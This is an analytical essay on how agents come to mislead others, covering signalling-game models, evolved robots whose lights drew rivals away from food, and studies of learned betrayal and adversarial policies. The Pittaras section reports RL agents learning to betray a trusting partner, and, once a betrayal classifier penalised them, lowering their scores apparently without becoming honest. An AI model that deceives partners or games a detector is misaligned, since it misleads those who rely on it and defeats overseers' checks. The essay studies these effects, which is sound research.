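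The opponent has so far kept making the same mistake. If every wasted trip reduced p by a tenth, the detour for food worth 5 would stop being worthwhile after four such trips, when p had fallen from 0.6 to 0.39. But an opponent has reason to stop following only if following no longer benefits it on average. *Co-operative and competitive signalling* analyses a simple game of food calls. One animal knows whether there is food and can call at a cost, and another can respond at a cost. If there is food and the second animal comes, each gets a payoff. Honest calling with a trusting response is stable only if each animal's payoff exceeds its own cost. When the animals' interests conflict, changing the cost of calling cannot make honesty stable in this game.

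That game leaves out the temptation in the berry field, because the caller does not care whether anyone comes when there is no food. But the condition on the receiver still applies. Suppose the opponent gains 5 from a meal, loses 2 on every trip, and gets nothing if it stays put. It should follow as long as the chance of finding food is above 40%. If the forager's honest walks lead to food 90% of the time and its detours never do, following is still worthwhile until about 56% of all walks are detours. An opponent that learns perfectly from its average results could therefore keep following despite a good deal of deception.

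The value of the food saved, V, also depends on how the food is distributed. A rival at a rich site takes little that the forager would have eaten, so V is small there. In *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*, Reggia, Schulz and colleagues simulated agents that starved if their food stores ran out. Signalling about food was most likely to evolve when food sites were hard to find but held a lot. This fits the model. However, the agents could only signal truthfully or stay silent, so the simulation could not show misleading signals evolving when sites were poor.

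### Trusting too much and telling too little apart

The detour works only on an opponent that follows, and how readily it follows depends on how much it has learned to trust the sender. Suppose a sender indicates one of the two sites, by walking or calling, and is right 80% of the time. If an opponent observes ten signals, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An opponent that sees ten true signals and takes the observed frequency as its estimate of the sender's reliability will trust the sender completely.

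This opponent is overfitted because it concluded from a lucky run of true signals that the sender is always right. It goes to an empty site on one trip in five without ever expecting to. Its logarithmic loss is infinite the first time the sender is wrong, because it gave a false signal a probability of 0. A simple correction is to add one imaginary true signal and one imaginary false one before calculating the frequency. The estimate becomes 11/12, or about 0.92, and the average loss falls to 0.82 bits, not far above the 0.72 bits it would be if the opponent knew the sender's real reliability. More observations would also correct the error, because they would eventually include false signals.

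More observations do not help an underfitted opponent. Suppose it meets two senders equally often, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%. It cannot tell them apart, so it expects each to be right 60% of the time. After a million signals, its estimate would still be 60% for both, but it would be more confident in that estimate.

The unreliable sender misleads this opponent. A signal from this sender should lower the probability of food at the site it indicates from 0.5 to 0.3, but the opponent raises it to 0.6. With the reliable sender, the opponent trusts the signal too little. Its average loss is 1.15 bits with the unreliable sender and 0.80 with the reliable one. Overall it loses 0.97 bits, only slightly less than the 1 bit it would lose by ignoring both senders.

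If the opponent could tell the senders apart, it would go where the reliable one pointed and avoid where the other one pointed, choosing correctly 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% on average instead of 60%. If food is worth 5, this improvement is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 per signal, so an opponent does better to stay underfitted if the closer observation needed would reduce its reward by more than 1. Dawkins and Guilford (1991) argue in *The corruption of honest signalling* that animals receiving signals do better to settle for a less thorough assessment when assessing a signaller fully takes a lot of time or effort and the extra information is worth little. Some underfitting may therefore persist however long training lasts.

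Poor fit can even reduce an opponent's losses. Suppose the reliable sender becomes hungry and its signals are then right only half the time. An opponent that had learned the sender's old reliability exactly still expects 90% of signals to be right and loses 1.74 bits per signal, as in the hidden-hunger model. The underfitted opponent never fully learned how reliable the sender was, so it expects only 60% to be right and loses 1.03 bits.

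Underfitting can also protect the opponent by keeping the sender from learning to deceive it. If the opponent needs a belief of at least 0.7 to make a trip worthwhile, the underfitted opponent never follows anyone. For a forager considering the detour, p is then 0, and reward cannot turn an accidental detour into a habit. However, the opponent also misses all the food that the reliable sender could have led it to. An overfitted opponent can be similarly protected if it has learned to respond only to one exact way of walking, because it will not react to a new kind of feint.

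These results assume that the opponents have finished learning and that the senders never adapt to them. If the senders did adapt, the overfitted opponent would be in the most danger, because it follows every time and p is at its maximum.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The models so far concern signals about where food is. An agent can also signal how hungry it is, and here both sides may adapt. In Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, Maynard Smith tells the story of the poet Sir Philip Sidney, who lay wounded on a battlefield and gave his water bottle to a wounded soldier, saying that the soldier's need was greater. Maynard Smith wanted to know whether the soldier's signal that he was dying could be honest when he would also want the water if he were merely thirsty. Natural selection would not favor helping a stranger, so in the model the soldier is Sidney's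 brother.

Bergstrom and Lachmann's *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* describes a game between a donor, who holds an indivisible resource, and a signaller, who is either needy or healthy. Only the signaller knows which. The signaller's fitness is 1 if it gets the resource. If it doesn't, its fitness is 1 − a when needy and 1 − b when healthy, where a is larger than b. Giving the resource away reduces the donor's fitness from 1 to 1 − d. Signalling reduces the signaller's fitness by c, whether or not the donor responds. Because the two are relatives, each adds k times the other's fitness to its own, where k is their relatedness.

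Suppose the donor gives only in response to a signal. A needy signaller gets 1 − c + k(1 − d) if it signals and 1 − a + k if it stays silent. Signalling is better if a > c + kd. For a healthy signaller the same comparison uses b instead of a, so it stays silent if b < c + kd. Signallers are therefore honest when

a > c + kd > b

If b is greater than c + kd, a healthy signaller gains by exaggerating its need. The donor must also prefer to give to needy signallers and to refuse healthy ones, which requires a > d/k > b.

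We can check these inequalities against those that Catteeuw and Manderick, in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, take from Maynard Smith's 1991 paper. There a needy signaller dies without the resource, so a = 1, and a signal multiplies the signaller's chance of survival by 1 − c instead of subtracting c. The conditions on the signaller are the same. The donor's condition for giving to a needy signaller is slightly stricter, k(1 − c) > d instead of k > d, because signalling slightly lowers the chance that the resource will save the signaller.

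As an example with invented numbers, let a = 0.9, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and k = 0.5. Then kd is 0.1, and honesty requires a signal that reduces the signaller's payoff by between 0.2 and 0.8. If the signal reduces it by only 0.05, a healthy signaller gains 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15 every time it pretends to be needy and the donor believes it. The signaller does not have to intend anything, since a learning algorithm would strengthen the false signal just as it strengthened the detour. The condition is the same, pV > c, with p equal to 1 and V equal to b − kd.

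Hunger has opposite effects in the two models. In the berry field, a hungrier forager has more to gain from a misleading walk, so hunger encourages deception. In the Sidney game, a hungrier signaller will sacrifice more for the resource, and honest signalling can exist only because needy and healthy signallers differ in this way. A signal that requires a large sacrifice shows need because only a needy agent would find it worth sending.

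Maynard Smith noticed while working on the model that signals can be reliable without reducing the signaller's fitness when the two sides' interests do not conflict. If b is less than kd, a healthy signaller would lose more through its relative's sacrifice than it would gain from the resource, so it has no reason to lie.

### Is honesty worth its price?

Bergstrom and Lachmann accept that costly honesty can be stable but question whether it is useful. The lowest signal cost that keeps healthy signallers quiet is b − kd, which is what they would gain by lying. This cost doesn't depend on how many signallers are needy, but the benefit of telling needy and healthy apart does. If most signallers are needy, for example, a donor who always gives will rarely waste the resource, so signals add little.

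In the invented example, suppose half the signallers are needy. With honest signals at the minimum cost of 0.2, the signaller's average payoff is 1.2 and the donor's is 1.275. If nobody signals and the donor always gives, the payoffs are 1.4 and 1.3, so both sides do better without communication. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that this can happen over a range of values. In a version where need varies continuously and all levels are equally likely, it happens whenever relatedness is below about 0.82, as it is for full siblings (0.5).

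Signalling can also settle into a stable outcome between full honesty and silence, which Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, call the hybrid equilibrium. It arises when signalling reduces healthy signallers' fitness too little to keep them honest, and when a donor that knew nothing about the signaller's state would keep the resource. Needy signallers always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and the donor sometimes gives in response.

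With the same invented numbers, suppose that signalling lowers a signaller's payoff by c = 0.05 and that only one signaller in ten is needy. If donors believed every signal, all healthy signallers would bluff, and donors would then do better never to give. If donors never gave, nobody would signal. In equilibrium, healthy signallers bluff 5/9 of the time and donors give in response to a quarter of signals. A healthy signaller's average gain from bluffing, pV, is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which equals c.

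Five out of six signals are then false alarms, but the donor accounts for this. A signal raises its estimate that the signaller is needy from 1/10 to 1/6, which is correct on average. The donor is a perfectly fitted opponent, but individual signallers still mislead it a little. An overfitted donor, raised among honest signallers, would take every signal as proof of need and give every time.

Huttegger and Zollman argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that showing a population would stay at an equilibrium does not show that evolution would bring it there. Kane and Zollman therefore simulated natural selection in 1,000 randomly chosen games that had a fully honest equilibrium, with 1,000 starting populations for each. In almost half of these games, very few starting populations became honest. When signallers could use either a signal that reduced their fitness a little or one that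 reduced it more, partial honesty with the first signal was the more likely result in the vast majority of games.

Kane and Zollman think this may explain why several studies of real signals, including roosters' crowing and nestlings' begging, found no large cost. But some other studies found high costs, and low costs also fit other theories of honesty. Their simulations also leave out mutation and chance, so although they favor the hybrid equilibrium over honesty maintained by high signal costs, they don't show that it is the best explanation overall.

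*Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms* (Hamblin, 2007) tested a version of the game designed to show that honest signalling could survive a minority of cheats. One class of signallers was honest, and a second class, less closely related to the donor, always claimed to be needy. Hamblin first had to lower one of the published signal costs because the supposed equilibrium was not stable at the original value. In the simulations, populations reached that equilibrium reliably only if nearly half their members followed it at the start. Otherwise they usually settled on never signalling and always giving, which also gave a higher payoff, 1.32 per encounter against 1.16.

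### What reinforcement learners do in the game

The conditions for honesty come from comparing payoffs, without any assumption about how agents learn. Kane and Zollman, and also Hamblin, modeled populations that changed by selection. Reinforcement learners instead adjust their behavior in response to their own rewards, and their results depend on what they have the chance to learn.

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of reinforcement learners play the game for 500 rounds. The signaller's most common strategy was never to signal. The donor usually kept the resource when relatedness was low and gave it when relatedness was high, but when the payoffs for giving and keeping were close, only 48% of runs produced a donor that always gave. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling.

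This conclusion is too strong. In each run the signaller was either always needy or always healthy, so there was nothing for a signal to reveal. The theoretical argument has a similar gap, because it compares signalling with silence while holding the donor's action fixed. Under that assumption a costly signal can never benefit the signaller, since it can only help by changing what the donor does.

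Catteeuw and Manderick did make need uncertain. They simulated 100 learners, each playing about 10,000 games as signaller and 10,000 as donor. Honest signalling emerged from random behaviour in only a small part of the range where it would have been stable. In much of the rest, the learners settled on silence and constant giving, as Hamblin's populations had.

Honesty and bluffing also coexisted in some games where full honesty was not stable. In one example, half the signallers were needy, relatedness was 0.25, and signalling reduced the signaller's chance of survival by 10%. A healthy signaller without the resource survived with probability 0.8, as did a donor that gave the resource away. For a healthy signaller, a successful bluff was worth 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.1, while silence was worth 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. After training, needy signallers almost always signalled and healthy ones bluffed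 about half the time. Donors gave the resource in response to about 90% of signals.

Catteeuw and Manderick interpret this as an equilibrium, in which signallers have learned how much bluffing donors will tolerate. But their payoffs suggest that the donors tolerated too much. If healthy signallers bluff half the time, they send a third of all signals. A donor that responds to a signal by giving gets 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.025. A donor that keeps the resource gets 1 if the signaller is needy and 1 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 1.18 if it is healthy, which averages 1.06, so the donors would have done better to ignore the signals.

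The donors may have failed to discover this because they rarely experimented. Each learner chose its action at random in only 1% of games and otherwise did what had seemed best so far. A donor that by bad luck refused several signallers who really were needy would rate refusing below giving, and would then hardly ever refuse again. If this is what happened, the bluffing persisted at that level partly because the donors had learned too little about refusing.

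## Experiments with robots and trained agents that compete for food

The berry-field models fix the benefit of a misleading walk in advance. When robots evolve together, the benefit of a misleading signal depends on how many rivals gather around the food and how they respond to what they see, both of which change over the generations. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), colonies of robots searched for food while carrying lights that they could switch on and off. Nobody programmed the robots to use the lights for any purpose, but under one set of conditions they evolved to shine them away from the food.

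### Robots with blue lights

Each colony consisted of ten simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, which the robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey at the food and black at the poison. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost a point for every 50 milliseconds at the poison, and its score was the total over ten one-minute trials. Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it.

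Every robot also had a ring that could glow blue, which the others could see with their cameras. Glowing did not reduce a robot's score. A neural network with 30 connections used what the robot sensed to set the speed of each of its two tracks and whether its ring glowed. The robot's artificial genome set the strength of the connections. In the first generation the genomes were random, so the robots began with no tendency to seek food and no particular response to blue light.

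After each generation, the experimenters chose a fifth of the robots as parents and bred the next generation from their genomes, with some mutation and mixing. They varied two conditions, which gave four treatments. The robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and the parents were either the highest-scoring individuals or all the members of the highest-scoring colonies. Floreano and colleagues ran each treatment 20 times, with 100 colonies over 500 generations, and also ran control colonies whose blue lights did not work. At the end they loaded evolved genomes into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

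*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, a doctoral thesis on these robots (Mitri, 2009), reports that in three of the treatments, colonies with working lights scored between 7% and 17% more than the controls. When the robots were identical and selection favoured whole colonies, 12 of the 20 runs ended with robots that glowed near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight runs the robots glowed near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Glowing near the food scored higher, about 260 points against 197, but no run switched to it in the last 200 generations. If the robots had changed where they glowed but not how they responded to blue light, they would have driven the wrong way.

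The fourth treatment combined unrelated robots with selection of the best individuals, so the members of a colony were rivals. In all 20 runs, these robots tended to glow when far from the food. Their colonies scored 4.7% less than the controls, according to Mitri. In 17 of the 20 runs, the robots still drove towards the light, although one might expect them to evolve to ignore or avoid it.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots' light first became a cue to food by accident. In the early generations the robots glowed at random, but because they gathered at the food, their light accurately indicated where it was, and other robots evolved to approach it. Once robots responded to the light, glowing near the food attracted competitors, while glowing elsewhere could draw them away. They suggest that robots then evolved to glow far from the food as "a deceptive strategy for decreasing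 competition". Two findings support this explanation. Robots that could only glow at random did evolve to approach the light, and in the competitive treatment the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as would be expected if following the light was becoming less useful.

If this explanation is right, the accidental stage misled nobody, because robots that glowed at random while feeding accurately revealed the location of the food, without benefiting from it. The misleading lights came later, after other robots had come to respond to light. They are therefore an example of learned deception, which persisted because it benefited the robots that used it, and the experiment gives little support to the idea that accidents themselves mislead. It does show that an accident can lead others to rely on a signal, which later deception requires.

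### Concealing food and lying about it

A robot can keep rivals away from food by staying dark while it feeds, which is concealment, or by glowing somewhere else, which is closer to a lie. Mitri and colleagues followed the competitive treatment generation by generation, and their results look more like concealment.

They measured how much the light revealed. At each moment until a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view by how much blue light came from each, and noted which quarter contained the food. If p₁ is the share of moments in which the food was in the brightest quarter, p₂ the share in which it was in the second brightest, and so on, the information in the light is

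I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

This measure is 0 if the food is equally often in each quarter, ranked by brightness, and 1 if the food's quarter always has the same rank. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, which is about how informative a light would be if the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

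A robot that glowed beside the food now attracted other robots, and selection began to favour robots that stayed dark there. After generation 52, robots glowed less often near the food than near the poison, and in almost every generation less often than elsewhere in the arena. By then, the light had become much less informative. The robots' response to it changed more slowly. Their attraction to blue light grew until about generation 36, even though the light had been getting less informative for 20 generations. Their response may have been out of date, like that of an opponent that has learned its neighbour's old habits. Alternatively, the light may still have been worth following, and their attraction to it may have still been rising to match its value.

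The information never fell to zero, and on average the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakened selection. When few robots follow the light, a robot loses little by glowing near the food, so selection does little to remove the mutations that make it glow. The direct evidence is modest, since the correlation between the robots' attraction to light and the strength of selection against glowing near food averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. When the experimenters made mutations a hundred times rarer, robots near the food glowed 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the light remained as informative as before because more robots were gathered at the food.

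Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never glowed near food, while 11.2% glowed there more than half the time. About a third of the robots avoided blue light.

Mitri and colleagues call this the suppression of information. Their index alone could not show that the light had become misleading, since it would also equal 1 if the food were always in the darkest quarter. The robots' continued attraction to the light suggests that it was still a weak sign of food. An experimenter could distinguish concealment from luring by disabling the lights only when robots were away from the food. If the lights had worked as lures, the robots that relied on them would then score lower.

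The popular account of these robots is less cautious. Yong (2009) reported the study for National Geographic under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) still describes the robots in the 2007 work as teams that misled their competitors. But the competitive treatment had no teams, and the robots that followed a misleading light belonged to the same colony as the robot that sent it. Mitri's thesis reports the 2007 results in nearly the same words as the original paper but no longer calls the signalling in this treatment deceptive.

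### Which robots lost by following the light?

In her thesis, Mitri reserves "deceptive" for signals that leave receivers worse off than if they had not perceived them. The 4.7% loss seems to meet this condition, because colonies with lights did worse than colonies without them. But she found that the loss was concentrated in very few robots. She scored each robot's response to blue light from −1 (always repelled) to 1 (always attracted). Robots with a response of 0.09 performed best, averaging 0.29 on a scale where 1 means spending every moment at the food. Robots with responses between −0.29 and 0.37 made up 97.7% of the population, and their performance did not differ significantly from the best. The other 2.3% averaged only 0.01.

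Mitri concludes that this small group accounts for the lower performance of colonies with lights, but the group probably explains only part of the loss. If these robots had performed as well as the best, the population's average would have risen by 0.023 × 0.28, or about 0.006. That is roughly 2% of 0.29, less than half of the 4.7% loss. The rest of the loss may be spread too thinly over the other robots for the comparison to detect.

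Robots that were too strongly attracted to the light, or too strongly repelled by it, performed worst. They are the closest these experiments come to poorly fitted opponents, although their poor fit came from their genomes rather than from too much or too little practice. The typical robot was well fitted, since it approached the light only slightly, which was roughly the right response to such a weak cue.

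Another experiment in the thesis shows that conflict between robots made their signals less reliable. Mitri evolved groups of eight at five levels of relatedness and found that more closely related robots produced more reliable lights (rank correlation 0.59) and performed better (0.76). When she made the robots unable to see blue light, the link between relatedness and performance was no longer significant. So relatedness had improved performance through the lights, not just by making selection more efficient. The total amount of glowing did not differ significantly between the levels, so counting flashes alone would not have revealed the change in reliability. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, report a similar effect in bacteria, whose honest signalling weakened when relatedness was reduced.

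None of these robots could be hungry. Each moment at the food earned a robot one point, however long it had already been feeding. The nearest thing to an internal need was a unit in the network that switched to 1 at the food and, once the robot left, lost 5% of its value every 50 milliseconds, falling to 36% after one second and below 1% after five. This gave the robot a brief memory of food, but the unit's value was effectively the same whether the robot had eaten ten seconds earlier or not at all. The pressure to mislead came from crowding around the food and from selection that let only the best fifth of the robots reproduce.

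### A game in which hunger garbles messages

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) suggests that hunger or a poorly fitted opponent could cause accidental deception. The short paper, presented as a poster at a workshop on machine learning safety, describes a game in which software agents need each other's help to eat. Each agent lives in its own grid, where food appears at random locations, and can see every grid except its own. In each round, the agents take turns in random order. On its turn, an agent sends messages about where the others' food is, then uses the messages it has received to choose a location in its own grid. If there is food there, the agent eats it and gains a reward.

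Truthful messages let everyone eat. But food that nobody eats reappears in the next round at a random place, possibly in another agent's grid. An agent that sends its partner to an empty location may therefore get the partner's food later.

Pittaras's agents do have a hunger variable. An agent that fails to eat on its turn becomes hungrier, and hunger adds noise to the messages it sends. This gives a selfish agent a reason not to starve its partner, whose messages would soon become unreliable. An agent's hunger therefore first harms whoever relies on its messages, whereas agents in Yoshida and Man's simulations have what they call a vulnerable body, so an agent in poor condition finds it harder to look after itself.

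Pittaras tested the game with two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a grid of five tiles. Bob always told the truth. His message had one number for each tile, proportional to the reward of the food there, or 0 if the tile was empty. Each missed meal added 0.15 to an agent's hunger, h, and the game then shifted every number in that agent's messages by a random amount between −h and h.

These rules determine how often an honest but hungry agent will mislead its partner. Suppose that there is one piece of food in the partner's grid, that the number for its tile equals the reward v, and that the partner goes to the tile with the largest number. If v is at least 2h, the noise can never make an empty tile look best. Otherwise, with a = v/2h, the partner goes to the right tile with probability

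a + (1 − a⁵)/5

The table shows how often the message points to an empty tile if the sender starts with no hunger and then misses several meals in a row.

| Missed meals | Hunger | Food worth 0.25 | Food worth 0.5 | Food worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 39% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 52% | 26% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 59% | 39% | 5% |

Hunger first corrupts messages about low-value food, because the numbers in those messages are already small. These errors mislead by accident in the strict sense, since the sender chose a true message and gains nothing from the mistake.

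Pittaras's definition of betrayal excludes messages that mislead only because of noise. He looked at each message before the noise was added and counted it as a betrayal if the tile with the largest number contained no food. He also kept an honesty score, based on whether messages gave a true location when they arrived. Bob never lies, so any shortfall in his honesty score is due to hunger and directly measures accidental misleading. The shortfall appears to have been small, since Pittaras reports that the score stayed high and that only hunger affected it.

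### Did Alice learn to betray?

Alice learned by reinforcement over 100,000 steps. As training went on, she betrayed more often, sent honest messages less often, and earned more reward per step than Bob. Pittaras concludes that she had learned to betray because it was useful. The reinforcement condition was easy to meet because Bob followed a fixed policy and could not learn to distrust her.

However, the measure of betrayal does not distinguish betrayal from ignorance. The "intended" message is only the message before noise, so an agent that has not yet learned how to send messages will also count as betraying. If there is one piece of food on five tiles, a message chosen at random points to an empty tile 80% of the time. Ignorance cannot easily explain why betrayal increased during training, but it could account for part of the total at any point. A version of the game in which uneaten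 food disappeared would help to separate ignorance from betrayal, because Alice would gain nothing by leaving Bob's food uneaten.

Hunger and the noise it caused decreased for both agents during training, which is hard to reconcile with growing betrayal. If Alice was misleading Bob more often, he should have missed more meals and become hungrier. Pittaras takes the decrease as a sign that both agents became better at sending true locations. Alice may have betrayed Bob selectively, as the rules encourage her to, but this would not explain why his hunger fell. Pittaras describes the experiments as preliminary, and they cover only this pairing.

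Pittaras also tried to detect which messages were betrayals, using a classifier based on 33 features of play, such as hunger, rewards and past messages. Its macro F1 score, which averages accuracy on betrayals and on other messages, was 68%, compared with 49% for a baseline that guessed from probabilities. When he used the classifier to penalise betrayal during training, the agents learned to bring their betrayal scores close to zero, apparently without becoming honest.

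Pittaras mentions accidental deception only in his list of future work, where he proposes studying other patterns of dishonesty, such as "'accidental' deception derived from hunger or under/overfitted opponent". He does not define the term further or test either cause. His experiment included hunger and an opponent, Bob, that trusted every message, but he did not compare runs with different levels of hunger or compare Bob with a less trusting opponent.

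The game would also need changes before it could show how hunger affects behaviour. Alice observed only Bob's grid and his messages, not her own hunger, so she could not directly base her decisions on it. Hunger affected what she transmitted because a rule of the game made it do so. The error rates in the table follow from that rule and are not evidence that hunger would garble an agent's messages without it.

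### Newer experiments with foragers

An October 2026 experiment gives a reason to be careful with the 2007 result. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved pairs of simulated robots that could detect a food patch only when on top of it. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could tell which direction the signal came from. The two robots shared a genome, and selection favoured pairs that spent more time on the food, so neither had any reason to deceive the other.

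In one of three runs, the robots signalled 96% of the time on the food and 1% of the time off it. In another they never signalled. In the third they signalled 82.5% of the time on the food and 99.8% of the time off it. Montes-Gonzalez calls this third strategy a beacon, because it tells the partner where the sender is. All three strategies worked about equally well. Robots can therefore evolve to signal more away from food even when their interests coincide. This pattern alone does not establish that the robots of 2007 were deceiving each other, and the drop in their colonies' performance is better evidence that they were.

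Montes-Gonzalez also evolved robots in three runs in a larger arena, where the strategies no longer performed equally. Robots that signalled on the food spent 55% of their time there, robots that never signalled spent 39%, and robots with a beacon spent only 23%. Montes-Gonzalez suggests that a beacon can lead the receiver astray, which would be accidental misleading between partners, but the evidence is mixed. When the experimenter scrambled the direction of the signals in the beacon run, the robots' time on food fell from 23% to 3%, so the signals were still useful to them. These robots may have evolved a poor way of searching, and each strategy appeared in only one of the large-arena runs.

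These robots did receive a hunger value as an input. It rose while they were away from food and fell while they were on it, but it did not change what the food was worth, since only time on the food counted. The experiment did not vary or remove hunger, so it cannot show whether hunger influenced the signals.

One set of runs does provide weak evidence about hunger. In these runs, a mechanism modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures thought to select actions, chose between the evolved network and built-in behaviours such as exploring. Hunger originally pushed the robots to explore with a weight of 0.6. When the weights could evolve, the weight from hunger to exploring fell in all three runs, to 0.48, 0.13 and −0.19. If hungry robots wander less, their movements should be easier to interpret. But evolution also weakened the built-in tendency to avoid obstacles, so the hunger weight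 may have fallen because built-in behaviours interfered with the network, and not because of anything specific to hunger.

Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, studied a cue that its sender could not control. Their agents learned by reinforcement to search for targets they could not see. The agents could see only each other, and an agent that had just found a target carried a visible tag for a while. In the cooperative version, a target found by one agent remained available to the others, so it was always worth heading for a tagged agent. In the competitive version, the target was empty for everyone until it recovered, so a tag on a nearby agent showed where food had just been. Agents that could see only a short distance gained nothing by following the tag, and training barely changed how they responded to it. Agents that could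 see further did benefit from following it, because the target might have recovered by the time they arrived.

So the same tag can be a good or a bad guide, depending on how quickly food returns, and agents learned to follow it only where doing so helped them. An agent trained in the cooperative version would presumably be misled if moved to the competitive one, but Muñoz-Gil and colleagues do not report such a test. Their agents also had no hunger variable, and every target earned the same reward.

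Other researchers remove accidental cues on purpose. In *From Grunts to Lexicons*, a 2025 study of language emerging among foraging agents, the agents cannot see one another, so that they can communicate only through explicit messages. This makes sense for studying language, but it rules out mistakes like the one in the berry field.

### What these experiments can say about hunger

In the 2007 and 2009 robot experiments, crowding and selection were enough for misleading or secretive signals to evolve, so hunger is not necessary. The experiments don't show whether hunger would have made the signals less reliable. To find out, researchers could give the same robots an energy level that runs down during a trial, start some low and others high at random, and compare how often observers go to the wrong place after watching robots from each group. Randomising the starting level matters because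 a robot that is bad at finding food, for example, would be hungry and would also mislead observers, even if hunger itself had no effect.

Crowding would need to vary separately from hunger. When only eight of the ten robots fit at the food, a hungry robot that accidentally draws rivals away gains a place, so evolution could make that behavior regular. The robot would have much less to gain if all ten fit without pushing. If observers still made more mistakes about hungry robots in the roomier arena, hunger would be the more likely cause.

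In these experiments, evolution changed the networks only between generations, whereas hunger changes within a single trial. Over hundreds of generations, both the hungry robots and the robots watching them would adapt to the usual pattern of hunger, and the mistakes of the early generations might disappear. An experimenter who looked only at generation 500 could therefore conclude that hunger does not mislead robots, even though it had misled many at the start.

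## Experiments with opponents that learned too little or too narrowly

In the foraging experiments, observers evolved or trained alongside the agents they watched, and nobody varied how well the observers fitted those agents. Some researchers who study competitive games came closer to doing this by freezing a trained agent and searching for behaviour that would defeat it. Others gave simulated negotiators deeper or shallower models of one another. None of these game experiments included hunger, so any false beliefs in them must have other causes.

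### Robots that lose by watching

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked agents that had already trained for a very long time to control simulated robots in two-player games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The other two games were sumo bouts, one between humanoid robots and one between four-legged "ants". Each agent could sense its own joints and see the positions of its opponent's joints.

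The agents under attack, called victims, had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy and trained a new opponent, the adversary, against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary could not inspect the victim's network. It received a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw, with no separate reward for confusing the victim.

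As the blocker in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. In humanoid sumo, where the adversary would lose by falling, it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. But against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary trained opponents won.

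To check that the adversary was working through what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's movements from the runner. In what the runner saw, they replaced the opponent's position with a fixed one, typical of the start of a game. This change raised a normal blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary the runner won 99% of games.

An ideal reasoner with accurate expectations never does worse on average with more information. The runner did much worse with it, so it must have responded to what it saw in a way that was badly wrong for this opponent. In the hidden-hunger model, the opponent that had trained only on fed foragers had the same problem, since on hungry days it would have done better to ignore the walk.

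It is less clear that the runner was overfitted to its training partners. Gleave and colleagues argue that it was not, because their victims could beat a range of opponents. They also tested two opponents that had not been trained to win, one that moved at random and one that was limp. These behaved nothing like the victims' usual partners, yet they won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. The victims had therefore learned something more general than their partners' habits, but it had gaps that a determined search could find.

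In accidental deception, a hungry or exploring agent is more like the random opponent than the adversary, because its behaviour is unusual but nobody has selected it for its effect on the observer. In most of these games, such behaviour had little effect on the victims. The random and limp opponents did win 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, but this need not mean that the kicker was confused, since a goalkeeper lying still in front of the goal wins whenever the kicker misses.

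The blindfold limited what the runner could see but did not change its training. Gleave and colleagues did not compare victims trained for different lengths of time or with more varied partners, so in this part of the study poor fit is inferred from the results.

### A false belief or a failure on unfamiliar input?

The walk in the berry field misleads the opponent because it is evidence about something the opponent can't see. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner sees the exact positions of the blocker's joints, so it could be wrong mainly about what the blocker will do next.

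Under the behavioural definition of belief in Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), a runner that believed the blocker was about to lunge, for example, would act as though it knew this. Nobody has tested whether these victims hold beliefs in this sense, and it is hard to think of a move they could expect from the blocker that would make falling over a sensible response.

To explain the defeats, Gleave and colleagues recorded a victim's network activity over 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent, built a statistical model of it, and calculated how probable the victim's activity was against other opponents. The activity was least probable against the adversary, but only slightly more probable against the random opponent. Since the random opponent almost never won in most games, unusual activity alone does not explain the defeats, and it cannot be used to infer what the victim expected.

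The adversary also did better in humanoid sumo, where it controlled 24 of the numbers that the victim observed, than in ant sumo, where it controlled 15. This is consistent with victims failing on unfamiliar input, because controlling more numbers allows more unfamiliar combinations. But the difference could also arise because the ant has four legs and is harder to topple.

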